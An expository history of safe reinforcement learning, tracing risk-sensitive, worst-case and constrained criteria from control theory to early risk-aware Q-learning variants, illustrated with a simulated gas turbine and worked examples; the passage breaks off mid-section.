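# How safe reinforcement learning became a field of its own

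## Reinforcement learning, safety and what counts as a separate field

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to prevent serious harm from systems that learn by trial and error, both while they learn and once they are in use. Control theorists were already including risk in their objectives in the 1970s, and the first learning algorithms that took account of risk appeared in 1994. Yet researchers began to treat safety as a separate problem only around 2008, and the survey that named and organised the work came out in 2015. Whether that counts as a delay, and what caused it, depends largely on how one defines "safe" and "a field".

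### The vocabulary, on a gas turbine

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and receives a number that measures how well things are going, but nobody shows it the right answer. A small simulated gas turbine will serve as a running example. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues built it at Siemens for *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). It mimics a real problem with gas turbines, whose combustion chambers start to hum at high power. Heavy humming damages the turbine.

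Researchers call the learner, here the turbine's controller, the agent, and everything it acts on the environment. At each time step the agent observes a state. For the turbine this is two numbers, the fuel level $f$ (between 0 and 1) and the humming $h$. It then takes one of three actions: cut the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. The environment moves to a new state and produces a reward, which is a single number. In the simulation, the new humming is the old humming times twice the new fuel level, and it never drops below a fifth of the fuel level. So humming dies away below half fuel and builds up above it. The reward goes up with power and down with excess humming:

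$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2$$

Hans and colleagues count any step with a reward below −1 as damaging. In their setting, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. A system with this property, whether deterministic or random, is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. For example, Hans and colleagues used the policy "raise the fuel if it is at or below 0.4, otherwise cut it" to represent the plant's existing controller, which was safe but not very productive. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This matters for safety because later accidents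 also count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident 100 steps away weighs about 37% as much as the same accident now.

A value function assigns to each state the average return from that state onwards under a given policy. A state can have a high reward but a low value, so an agent that looks only at its current reward can fail to foresee damage. Suppose the turbine arrives at fuel 0.8 with humming at 4. The reward for that step is about 1.97, well above the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages. But the controller can no longer cut the fuel fast enough to prevent damage. If it cuts at every step, the humming still climbs to 6, then 8.4, then 10.9, and the third reward is about −3. Every other sequence of actions also ends in damage.

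An agent that knows the turbine's equations can work out a good policy without touching the machine. A model-free agent learns from experience alone, without knowing or estimating the probabilities that govern the environment. The best-known model-free algorithm is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and after every step it nudges that estimate:

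$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent had predicted and what it now expects. Several early risk-aware algorithms modify this update only slightly.

Policy search adjusts the policy's parameters directly, by gradients, evolution or some other search, without first learning the value of each action. For the turbine rule above, that could mean trying 0.45 instead of 0.4 and keeping the change if the return goes up.

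With either method, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions that do not yet look best, because it cannot otherwise find out whether they are better. In the simplest approach, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If ε is 10% and the controller chooses among three actions once a minute, it will raise the fuel at random about 48 times a day.

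### What an average leaves out

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk-neutral criterion, because the spread of the outcomes plays no part in it. (They also define "return" as already being an expectation. The more common usage, in which the return is the random sum itself, suits a discussion of risk better, since an average has no spread.)

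Suppose a cautious policy earns a return of exactly 100 every day. An ambitious one has a 99% chance each day of earning 112 and a 1% chance of wrecking the turbine, for a return of −900. Its average is 0.99 × 112 − 0.01 × 900 = 101.88, so it is the better policy under the risk-neutral criterion, even though the chance of at least one wreck in 100 days is about 63%.

The penalty of −900 was arguably too small, since any figure worse than −1,088 reverses the choice. Judging policies by their average return is also reasonable in itself. A company with a thousand turbines that really can replace one for 900 units should run the ambitious policy, because its actual return per turbine will be close to the average.

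The right penalty is hard to find because it depends on how often the wreck happens, which nobody knows before training starts. If the wreck comes once in 1,000 days instead of once in 100, the penalty has to be worse than −11,888 to have the same effect. A model-free agent also can only average over what has happened to it. Over 500 days of the rarer version, it has about a 61% chance of never seeing a wreck. In that case the ambitious policy appears to yield a steady 112 a day, and no penalty, however large, makes any difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a violation may be unacceptable during training, and that a smooth numerical penalty may be unable to represent it.

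Researchers have written safety into the problem in four main ways, which García and Fernández sort roughly as follows:

- The worst-case criterion picks the policy whose worst possible return is best, which here means the cautious one, however rare the wreck.
- The risk-sensitive criterion maximises one objective in which a parameter sets how heavily variability or bad outcomes count, so the choice between the two policies depends on that parameter.
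- The constrained criterion maximises expected return among the policies that keep one or more other quantities within stated limits, such as an average of one wreck per 1,000 days.
- Changed exploration leaves the objective alone and alters how the agent picks actions while it learns, with the help of outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

The boundaries are not sharp, because a new objective also changes how the agent explores, as García and Fernández themselves point out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained criterion as now the most common of the four.

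### A safe policy and safe learning

The worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria all describe a good finished policy. By themselves, they don't address the damage an agent may do while learning one. Researchers have repeatedly confused the safety of the finished policy with the safety of the learning process.

A standard classroom exercise shows the difference between learning a good policy and behaving safely while learning it. An agent has to cross a grid from a start to a goal, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1. Stepping off the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning with 10% random actions finds the shortest route. The grid is deterministic, so the agent never falls once the random actions stop. During learning, however, it travels along the edge, and a random action occasionally sends it over.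 A related algorithm called Sarsa, whose estimates allow for the random actions, settles on a longer path away from the cliff and collects more reward while it learns. Q-learning does better if only the finished policies are scored, but on a real cliff one might well prefer Sarsa.

Conversely, an agent that trains entirely in a simulator damages no real equipment while it learns, but it can still learn a policy that wrecks a real turbine. This can happen because the simulator modelled the humming incorrectly, or because the objective was risk-neutral and the policy's expected gains outweighed the damage.

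In 2008, Hans and colleagues wrote that random exploration is not safe and that an optimal policy is not necessarily safe either. They added that if the optimal policy is unsafe, an agent that explores in the conventional way is bound to take damaging steps. They focused on safety during learning because they had in mind industrial plants built for production, where an operator cannot sacrifice turbines to train an agent.

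Definitions of safe reinforcement learning have shifted on when the constraints must hold. García and Fernández define the field as learning policies for problems where performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" includes methods that provide protection only during learning or only once the policy is finished. Kushwaha and colleagues state the goal as satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment", which is a much stronger requirement. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, treats "safe results" and "safe exploration" as separate terms and counts constrained methods as able to deliver both. These methods need extra mechanisms to do so, because an agent that starts with no knowledge of its costs has no way to keep them within a limit from the first step.

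The distinction also affects when one dates the start of the subject. Work on the safety of finished policies was well under way by 1994, and long before that in control theory. There is much less work on safety during learning, and most of it came later.

### When a topic becomes a field

Existing definitions of an academic discipline are a little too broad for safe reinforcement learning. Krishnan's *What Are Academic Disciplines?* lists six characteristics: an object of research, accumulated specialist knowledge about it, organising theories and concepts, a technical language, specific research methods, and some institutional form, such as a subject taught at universities. Safe reinforcement learning would struggle to meet the last of these even today, and García and Fernández call it only a subfield. Philosophers of science have also used a smaller unit, the field, which consists of a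 central problem and the facts, techniques and concepts that bear on it. This definition fits better, but the start of a field is hard to date because one person can publish a central problem ten years before anyone else takes it up.

A workable test looks for signs that a historian can check in the published record:

- a shared name
- a shared statement of the problem
- common test problems, so that one group can compare its results with another's
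- papers that cite one another
- meetings
- a survey

These signs deserve different weights. A name is weak evidence, because it is easy to coin and two groups can use the same one for different things. Citations are better evidence, because they show that people were reading each other's work. A survey is ambiguous, because it may record a field that already exists or create one by collecting papers whose authors had never heard of each other. Tracking when each sign appeared is therefore more informative than dating the field from the point when all six were present. The periods that follow give three different dates, depending on which sign is used.

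If a field begins when it has a name and a meeting, safe reinforcement learning began in 2002. That December, Perkins and Barto (2002) used the phrase in the title of a journal paper, *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The same year, AAAI, the main American society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*. Its contents list has ten papers, and only one, an earlier version of the Lyapunov work, has "reinforcement learning" in its title. Others are on driver assistance, logic-based agents and safe learning in primates. The participants shared the word "safe", but it is not obvious that they were working on the same problem.

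If the field began when its problem was stated, it dates from 2008, when Hans and colleagues wrote that they "define and address the problem of safe exploration". Three of their seven references are earlier papers on risk in reinforcement learning, which they discuss and set aside as answers to a different question. They describe the state of the art without mentioning Perkins and Barto's journal article on safe reinforcement learning, published six years earlier. The omission is revealing, but it is weak evidence on its own because a six-page conference paper cannot cite everything.

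If a field is dated by the publication of a survey, safe reinforcement learning became a separate field in 2015, when García and Fernández published theirs. They complained that the area still had no established taxonomy, so they had to supply one.

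## Risk and constraints in control theory and operations research, 1952 to 1999

The worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria are older than the learning algorithms that use them. Economists, control engineers and operations researchers developed them between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly for investments, inventories and communication networks.

### Mean and variance

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that investors judge a portfolio by two numbers: the mean of its return and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean. Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, describe the classic version of the problem as maximising the expected return while the variance stays below a limit. García and Fernández write the same idea as one objective, in which $R$ is the return and $k$ is a price on variability:

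$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - k\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(R)$$

The ambitious turbine policy, which returns 112 on most days and occasionally −900, has a variance of about 10,139. The cautious policy, which always returns 100, therefore scores higher when $k$ exceeds roughly 0.00019.

Variance counts unusually high returns as risk. Suppose a third policy earns 100 on 99% of days and 1,112 on the other 1%. Its variance is also about 10,139, because the gap between its two outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before. It never earns less than the cautious policy, yet with $k = 0.001$ it scores 99.98, which is lower than the score for a certain 100. García and Fernández raise this objection and add that variance can understate very rare, very severe losses.

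Markowitz's investor chooses once, but a controller chooses at every step, which creates a further difficulty. The standard method for such problems is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before, and so on back to the start. This works only if the best plan for the remaining steps is also part of the best plan for the whole.

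Mean minus variance doesn't have that property. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin. On heads it receives 20 and stops. On tails it can either stop with nothing or flip again for 0 or 20. With $k$ = 0.2, the second flip has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so after tails it scores −10, while stopping scores 0. But a plan that includes the second flip yields 20 three times in four, so at the start it has a mean of 15, a variance of 75 and a score of 0. The plan without the second flip has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, and scores −10. Working backwards rejects the second flip and therefore selects the plan that scores lower at the start.

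The problem in the coin example arises more generally. Prashanth and Fu note that the variance of the discounted return obeys a recursive equation of the kind that dynamic programming uses. But the equation isn't monotone, so improving the later part of a plan can make the whole plan worse. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can then stop short of the best policy. Finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard even when every probability in the problem is known, so nobody has a fast method that works in all cases.

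### Exponential utility

Ronald Howard and James Matheson used a different objective in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), one that dynamic programming can handle. They maximised the certain equivalent, which is the sure amount that the decision maker would accept in exchange for the random return. With an exponential utility function, it is

$$U_b(R) = \frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{bR}\right]$$

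where the parameter $b$ sets the attitude to risk. For small $b$, this is close to mean and variance. Write $m$ for the mean of $R$. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{bR}\right] \approx 1 + bm + \frac{b^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[R^2]$$

and since $\log(1+x) \approx x - x^2/2$, the logarithm is about $bm + \frac{b^2}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[R^2] - m^2\right)$. The term in brackets is the variance. Dividing by $b$ leaves

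$$U_b(R) \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{b}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

So a negative $b$ penalises variability, a positive $b$ rewards it, and as $b$ approaches zero the objective turns into the ordinary expected return.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 9 and a fair coin that pays 0 or 20. The coin has the higher mean, 10. With $b = -0.1$, the expectation of $e^{bR}$ is $(1 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 0.568$. Its logarithm is about −0.566, and dividing by −0.1 gives the coin a value of about 5.66, so the agent takes the sure 9. With $b = -0.02$, the coin is worth almost exactly 9, so the agent is nearly indifferent.

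The sign of the parameter regularly causes confusion. García and Fernández define the risk-sensitive criterion so that a positive parameter means risk aversion, but when they expand the exponential objective they correctly find that a negative one does. The confusion arises partly because control theorists usually minimise costs, which reverses the sign. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) uses costs, so its positive parameter means risk aversion.

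García and Fernández also hold that exponential methods all equate risk with variance, which is fair for small $b$ but can be badly wrong for rare disasters. At $b = -0.001$, the ambitious turbine policy is worth 94.6, close to the mean-and-variance approximation of 96.8. At $b = -0.01$, the approximation gives 51, but the true value is about −440 because the exponential greatly magnifies the one bad day in a hundred. Occasional good luck also never lowers a policy's value under the exponential objective. At $b = -0.01$, the policy that earns 100 on most days and occasionally 1,112 is worth about 101, slightly more than a certain 100.

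Dynamic programming works here because adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the certain equivalent by exactly that sum. What the agent has already earned therefore has no effect on what it should do next. With $V_t(s)$ for the certain equivalent of everything from step $t$ onwards, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the backward recursion is

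$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \frac{1}{b}\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{bV_{t+1}(s')} \right\}$$

Howard and Matheson used a recursion of this kind for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. For processes that never end, they gave a policy iteration procedure that finds the best stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state.

They did not discount later rewards, and their result does not generally hold with discounting. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, published in 1976, showed that under exponential utility with discounting, the best policy for an infinite horizon need not be stationary. Discounting shrinks the stakes over time, and an agent with a fixed $b$ is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small, so its effective parameter at step $t$ is $b\gamma^t$. If the agent is offered the same choice between the coin and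 the sure 9 at every step, with $b = -0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes the sure 9 for about the first 160 steps and the coin from then on. This behaviour makes little sense for a machine whose accidents are as bad in its second year as in its first. Coraluppi and Marcus describe variants that discount inside the recursion instead and do have stationary solutions, but in general the resulting policy no longer maximises the expected utility of any total.

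Control engineers took up the exponential objective quickly. In 1973 David Jacobson applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the standard textbook case in their field, and related it to games in which an opponent chooses the disturbances. Peter Whittle extended it in 1981 to systems that the controller observes only partially. But the parameter has remained hard to interpret. Chapman (2022), in *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems*, reports on a simulated thermostat that is penalized for leaving the range of 20 to 21 °C. In ten million simulated runs per setting, a more risk-averse parameter sometimes raised both the mean and the variance of the total cost. This can happen because the exponential responds to the whole distribution, and the variance formula holds only when the parameter is near zero. An engineer therefore can't assume that a more risk-averse setting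 will make the system steadier.

### The worst case

By 1971, control engineers were studying the worst-case criterion, which they call minimax control. Coraluppi and Marcus point out that the only thing that matters about a probability under this criterion is whether it is zero.

Minimax control is the limit of exponential utility as $b$ becomes very negative. The worst outcome then dominates the expectation of $e^{bR}$, and its probability $p$ contributes only a term $\frac{1}{b}\log p$, which goes to zero. The coin that pays 0 or 20 is worth 5.66 at $b = -0.1$, 0.69 at $b = -1$ and 0.07 at $b = -10$. Coraluppi and Marcus proved this limit for processes with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps.

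It is tempting to conclude that moving $b$ from zero towards minus infinity trades average performance smoothly against the worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus built a small counterexample with three actions, in terms of costs:

| Action | Possible total costs | Expected cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 98%; 0.01 or 2.01 with 1% each | 1.01 | 2.01 |
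| 3 | always 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A risk-neutral controller picks action 1, and a minimax controller picks action 3. A mildly risk-averse exponential controller, with a parameter of 0.1, picks action 2, which is worse than action 1 both on average and in the worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus conclude that the exponential criterion is a poor way to trade off average and worst-case performance.

The example could equally count against using the worst case to measure risk, since Action 2 looks bad only to someone who ignores how likely each outcome is. Action 2 cuts the chance of a cost around 2 from 50% to 1% and raises the average cost by 0.01, which most people would probably accept.

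Their own proposal was to minimise the expected cost among policies whose worst possible cost stays under a chosen bound. Tightening the bound can only lower the worst-case cost and raise the expected cost, so the designer knows what each adjustment will do. The controller becomes more complicated because it has to track the cost already incurred, which determines how much it can still risk.

### Limits on expected cost

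A bound on the expected cost is easier to work with than a bound on the worst cost, and it has a longer history. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action in each state produces a reward $r(s,a)$ and one or more separate costs $c_k(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_k$. With $R$ for the discounted sum of the rewards over a run and $C_k$ for the discounted sum of the $k$-th cost, the problem is

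$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_k] \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

For the turbine, the cost could be 1 on every damaging step and 0 on all others. The constraint would then limit the expected number of damaging steps, with later ones counting for less.

Dynamic programming usually can't solve this problem directly because it needs a single objective, as Feinberg and Shwartz explain in the *Introduction* to their handbook on Markov decision processes. All the states share one limit, so the right action in one state depends on how much of that limit the others use up. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives an example with two possible starting states and only one step that counts. On the right, the agent can only stay, which earns one safety point. On the left, it can stay and gain nothing, or move, which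 earns a reward of 1 but loses one safety point. The average number of safety points must not fall below zero. If every run starts on the left, the agent can never move. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, the points from those runs allow it to move in a third of the runs that start on the left.

The solution was to stop looking for actions and look for frequencies instead. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. With $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that it does so at step $t$, the share is

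$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right]$$

The expected return is then just the sum of $r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ divided by $1-\gamma$, and the same goes for each cost. Both are linear in $x$. This turns the whole problem into a linear program, in which a linear quantity is maximised subject to linear equations and inequalities. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, it reads:

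$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s' \\
& \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_k \;\text{ for every } k
\end{aligned}$$

The equations in the middle require that the agent be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The solution gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$ and can do anything in states the agent never visits. A policy that uses memory of the past cannot do better here, because some stationary policy produces exactly the same frequencies.

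D'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne each published linear programs for unconstrained Markov decision processes in 1960. In *Derman's book as inspiration* (2012), Kallenberg traces the study of constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. For long-run averages, Derman showed that a stationary policy is enough as long as the system eventually settles into a single group of states under every deterministic policy. Kallenberg and his supervisor Arie Hordijk handled the case in which the system can end up trapped in one of several groups. The best policy may then have to change over time, and Kallenberg concedes that the general algorithm needs too many calculations to be practical. In his 1983 monograph *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, he wrote that linear programming was, as far as he knew, the only technique for problems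 with added constraints. He also noted the advantage that many firms already had the software.

### Why the best policy may roll dice

The smallest example has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, while action B gives a reward of 4 and no cost. The expected cost per step may not exceed 0.3.

If the agent plays A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. Its best choice within the limit is $p = 0.3$, for an expected reward of 5.8. Without randomising, it would have to always play B, for an expected reward of 4, because always playing A breaks the limit.

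The Lagrangian approach puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost above the limit and then drops the limit:

$$L(p,\lambda) = 4 + 6p - \lambda(p - 0.3)$$

At $\lambda = 5$, the agent still does best by always playing A, and the maximum of $L$ is 6.5. At $\lambda = 7$, it never plays A, and the maximum is 6.1. The lowest maximum is 5.8, which equals the constrained optimum and occurs at $\lambda = 6$, the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is also the rate at which reward rises as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would add 0.6 of reward.

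For problems with finitely many states, linear programming theory implies that the two answers agree. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that under certain conditions they also agree for infinitely many states, provided the states can be listed one by one. His book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought the theory together. It covers occupation measures (the frequencies $x$), linear programs, Lagrangians and the amount of randomising required, for both discounted costs and long-run averages, and applies them to controlling a queue.

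When safety is expressed as a Lagrangian penalty, no fixed multiplier makes the agent choose the 30% mixture, even one the designer has calculated exactly. At $\lambda = 6$, action A is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and action B is also worth 4. The agent is indifferent between them, so it may play A every time, more than three times as often as the constraint allows. At any other value of $\lambda$, it strictly prefers A or B. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only the even mixture is safe if the opponent can respond. Similarly, the multiplier has to rise when the agent exceeds the limit and fall when the agent is below it.

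The same post remarks that randomising raises questions of accountability in applications such as autonomous driving, where somebody may have to explain why the car acted differently in the same situation. Forbidding it is computationally difficult, because even deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. Another option is to randomise less. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much the agent randomises over a whole run. For long-run averages, the two-action example needs no randomising. A fixed schedule that plays A on three steps in every ten also earns 5.8, although the action then depends on the time as well as the state.

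An agent may need to randomise when the constraint limits its average cost, but not under the worst-case bound of Coraluppi and Marcus. If an agent tosses a coin between two policies, its worst possible cost is that of the worse policy, while its expected cost lies between those of the two. Under the worst-case bound, it would therefore do at least as well using only one of the policies. A limit of 0.3 on the expected cost lets the agent incur a cost of 1 if it does so rarely enough, which suits the operator of a telephone network that occasionally delays a call.

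### Planning with a known model

All of these methods start from a complete description of the system. Kallenberg's 1983 monograph includes transition probabilities in the definition of a Markov decision problem, along with states, actions and rewards. Minimax control doesn't require the exact probabilities, but it does require the set of possible outcomes. Suppose an engineer divides the turbine's fuel into 21 levels and its humming into 200 bands. With three actions, the linear program has 12,600 variables, one for each combination of fuel level, humming band and action. The engineer must supply the probabilities of what follows each combination before solving the program.

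Given those numbers, the computation is harmless. A linear programming routine may consider thousands of policies that would destroy the turbine, but the operator installs only the policy it returns. The remaining danger is that the description is wrong. If the cost of action A is 2 instead of 1, the policy that plays it 30% of the time incurs an average cost of 0.6, twice the limit, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

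Safety during learning didn't arise as a problem for these researchers, because their controllers didn't learn by acting. Prashanth and Fu observe that research on risk in Markov decision processes and research on learning without a model both go back decades, but that mostly separate communities pursued them, with control theorists, operations researchers and financial mathematicians working on the first and computer scientists on the second. A model-free agent could borrow the first group's objectives but couldn't solve them in advance, because it has no costs to enter in the linear program and finds out what action A costs by taking it.

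## Risk enters reinforcement learning as a change of objective, 1994 to 2003

To make a model-free agent account for risk, researchers had to build risk into the learning rule. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, was among the first to try. He pointed out that decision theory offered many alternatives to the expected value, but that "most RL researchers have not concerned themselves with this subject until now". Over the next nine years, a few others took up the problem, mostly by taking an objective that control theorists or economists already used and looking for a small change to Q-learning that would optimize it.

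### Learning the worst case

Heger chose the worst-case criterion. García and Fernández reproduce his example, which has three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$, but its return can be as low as $44 + 2\gamma$. The second always returns $310 + 2\gamma$. A risk-neutral agent picks the first policy because its expected return is higher by 1, while a worst-case agent picks the second because the first could return 266 less.

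Heger called his algorithm $\hat{Q}$-learning and wrote it in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, García and Fernández give the update as

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right\}$$

It works as follows:

1. Set every estimate higher than any return the agent could possibly earn.
2. Take action $a$ in state $s$, and observe the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$.
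3. Add the reward to the discounted estimate of the best action in the new state.
4. If the sum is lower than the stored estimate, store the sum instead. Otherwise change nothing.

The update uses no step size or averaging, and estimates can only fall. The agent doesn't need to know how likely an outcome is, because a single occurrence is enough to lower the estimate permanently.

In the example of the two turbine policies, suppose each day is a separate decision that doesn't affect later days. The cautious policy returns 100, and the ambitious one returns 112 on 99% of days and −900 on the rest. If both estimates start at 200, they are 100 and 112 after one ordinary day with each policy. The agent runs the ambitious policy until the first wreck, when that policy's estimate drops to −900 and stays there. Under ordinary Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, the same wreck would lower an estimate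 of 112 to about 11, and another 21 ordinary days with the ambitious policy would bring it back above 100.

So $\hat{Q}$-learning does find the safe policy, but only by wrecking the turbine first, after about 100 days on average.

The table of estimates is another limitation, because large problems have too many states to list. Neural networks and other approximations can replace the table, but then the estimates may never converge to the right values. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, analysed how much performance an agent loses by acting on imperfect estimates, under both the worst-case criterion and the usual expectation-based one.

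Heger also proposed a softer criterion, the α-value, where α is a probability, not the step size. Returns below a policy's α-value occur with probability less than α, and the agent ignores them. With α at 5%, the ambitious turbine policy has an α-value of 112, so the agent prefers it. With α at 0.5%, its α-value is −900, so the agent prefers the cautious policy. This criterion deals with freak events but disregards the size of the ignored losses. At 5%, the ambitious policy would still score 112 if each wreck meant a loss of a million.

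### A worst-case agent on a cliff

In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested $\hat{Q}$-learning on a cliff grid with some randomness. Law (2005) reports in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that when the agent always took the action with the best estimate, it learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. If bad luck can send the agent over the edge on any route, every route has a fall in its worst case, and jumping immediately avoids the penalties for the steps before it. When the agent also took some random actions, it learned a risky path very close to the edge. Gaskett concluded that this degree of pessimism is suitable for little besides games against an adversary.

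The jump is the correct choice under the worst-case criterion, so the problem is the criterion, not the learning. When every policy can end in disaster, the worst cases barely differ, and trivial costs determine which policy ranks best. The criterion gives a much more sensible result for the turbine, where the cautious policy never causes a wreck.

Gaskett's compromise was β-pessimistic Q-learning, which mixes the best and the worst next action:

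$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\left((1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

At β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. A β-pessimistic agent plans as if it will sometimes take the worst action available to it. García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but that is slightly imprecise, because the minimum here is over the agent's own next actions, whereas Heger's is over the outcomes the environment might produce.

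This kind of pessimism builds up quickly over several steps. For example, an agent on a ledge might only be able to step forward, for a reward of −1, or jump off, for a reward of −100, which ends the run. With no randomness, no discounting and β = 0.5, stepping forward is worth −1 when the agent is one step from the goal. Two steps away, it is worth −1 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −51.5. Three steps away, it is worth −76.75, and seven steps away about −100.4, so the agent would choose to jump. In Gaskett's experiments, the β = 0.5 agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it reached the goal in some cases.

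### Why exponential utility was hard to learn

Exponential utility was another obvious candidate, since control theorists had used it for more than twenty years. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty. Model-free methods rely on a simple rule for learning an average one sample at a time:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha(x - v)$$

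Each new sample $x$ pulls the estimate $v$ towards itself, and the pulls cancel on average when $v$ is the mean. The certain equivalent under exponential utility is $\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{bx}]$, which has a logarithm outside the expectation. The agent sees only one sample at a time, and for a single sample the logarithm undoes the exponential:

$$\frac{1}{b}\log e^{bx} = x$$

If the agent averages these quantities, it gets the ordinary mean, and its aversion to risk disappears.

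One way around this is to average the exponentials and then take the logarithm. That works in principle, but rare events dominate the estimate. For the ambitious turbine policy with $b = -0.01$, an ordinary day contributes about 0.33 to the average and a wreck about 8,100. Over a hundred days, the policy's estimated value is 112 with no wrecks, −440 with one, and −509 with two.

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that nobody could formulate a model-free algorithm for exponential utility, a claim that turned out to be too strong. They also disliked that the best policy can change over time when later rewards are discounted. They found a drawback in each alternative they considered. With a penalty on variance, the best action depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Adding past rewards to the state solves that problem but makes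 the task larger. Punishing large losses more heavily in the reward itself requires a good deal of prior knowledge about the task.

### Weighting bad surprises more than good ones

Neuneier and Mihatsch, who worked at Siemens in Munich, left the rewards alone and changed how the agent reacts to surprises. The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is positive when things go better than the agent predicted and negative when they go worse. They multiplied it by a weight that depends on its sign:

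$$\chi_\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

The learning rule is otherwise the same as in Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\chi_\kappa\!\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

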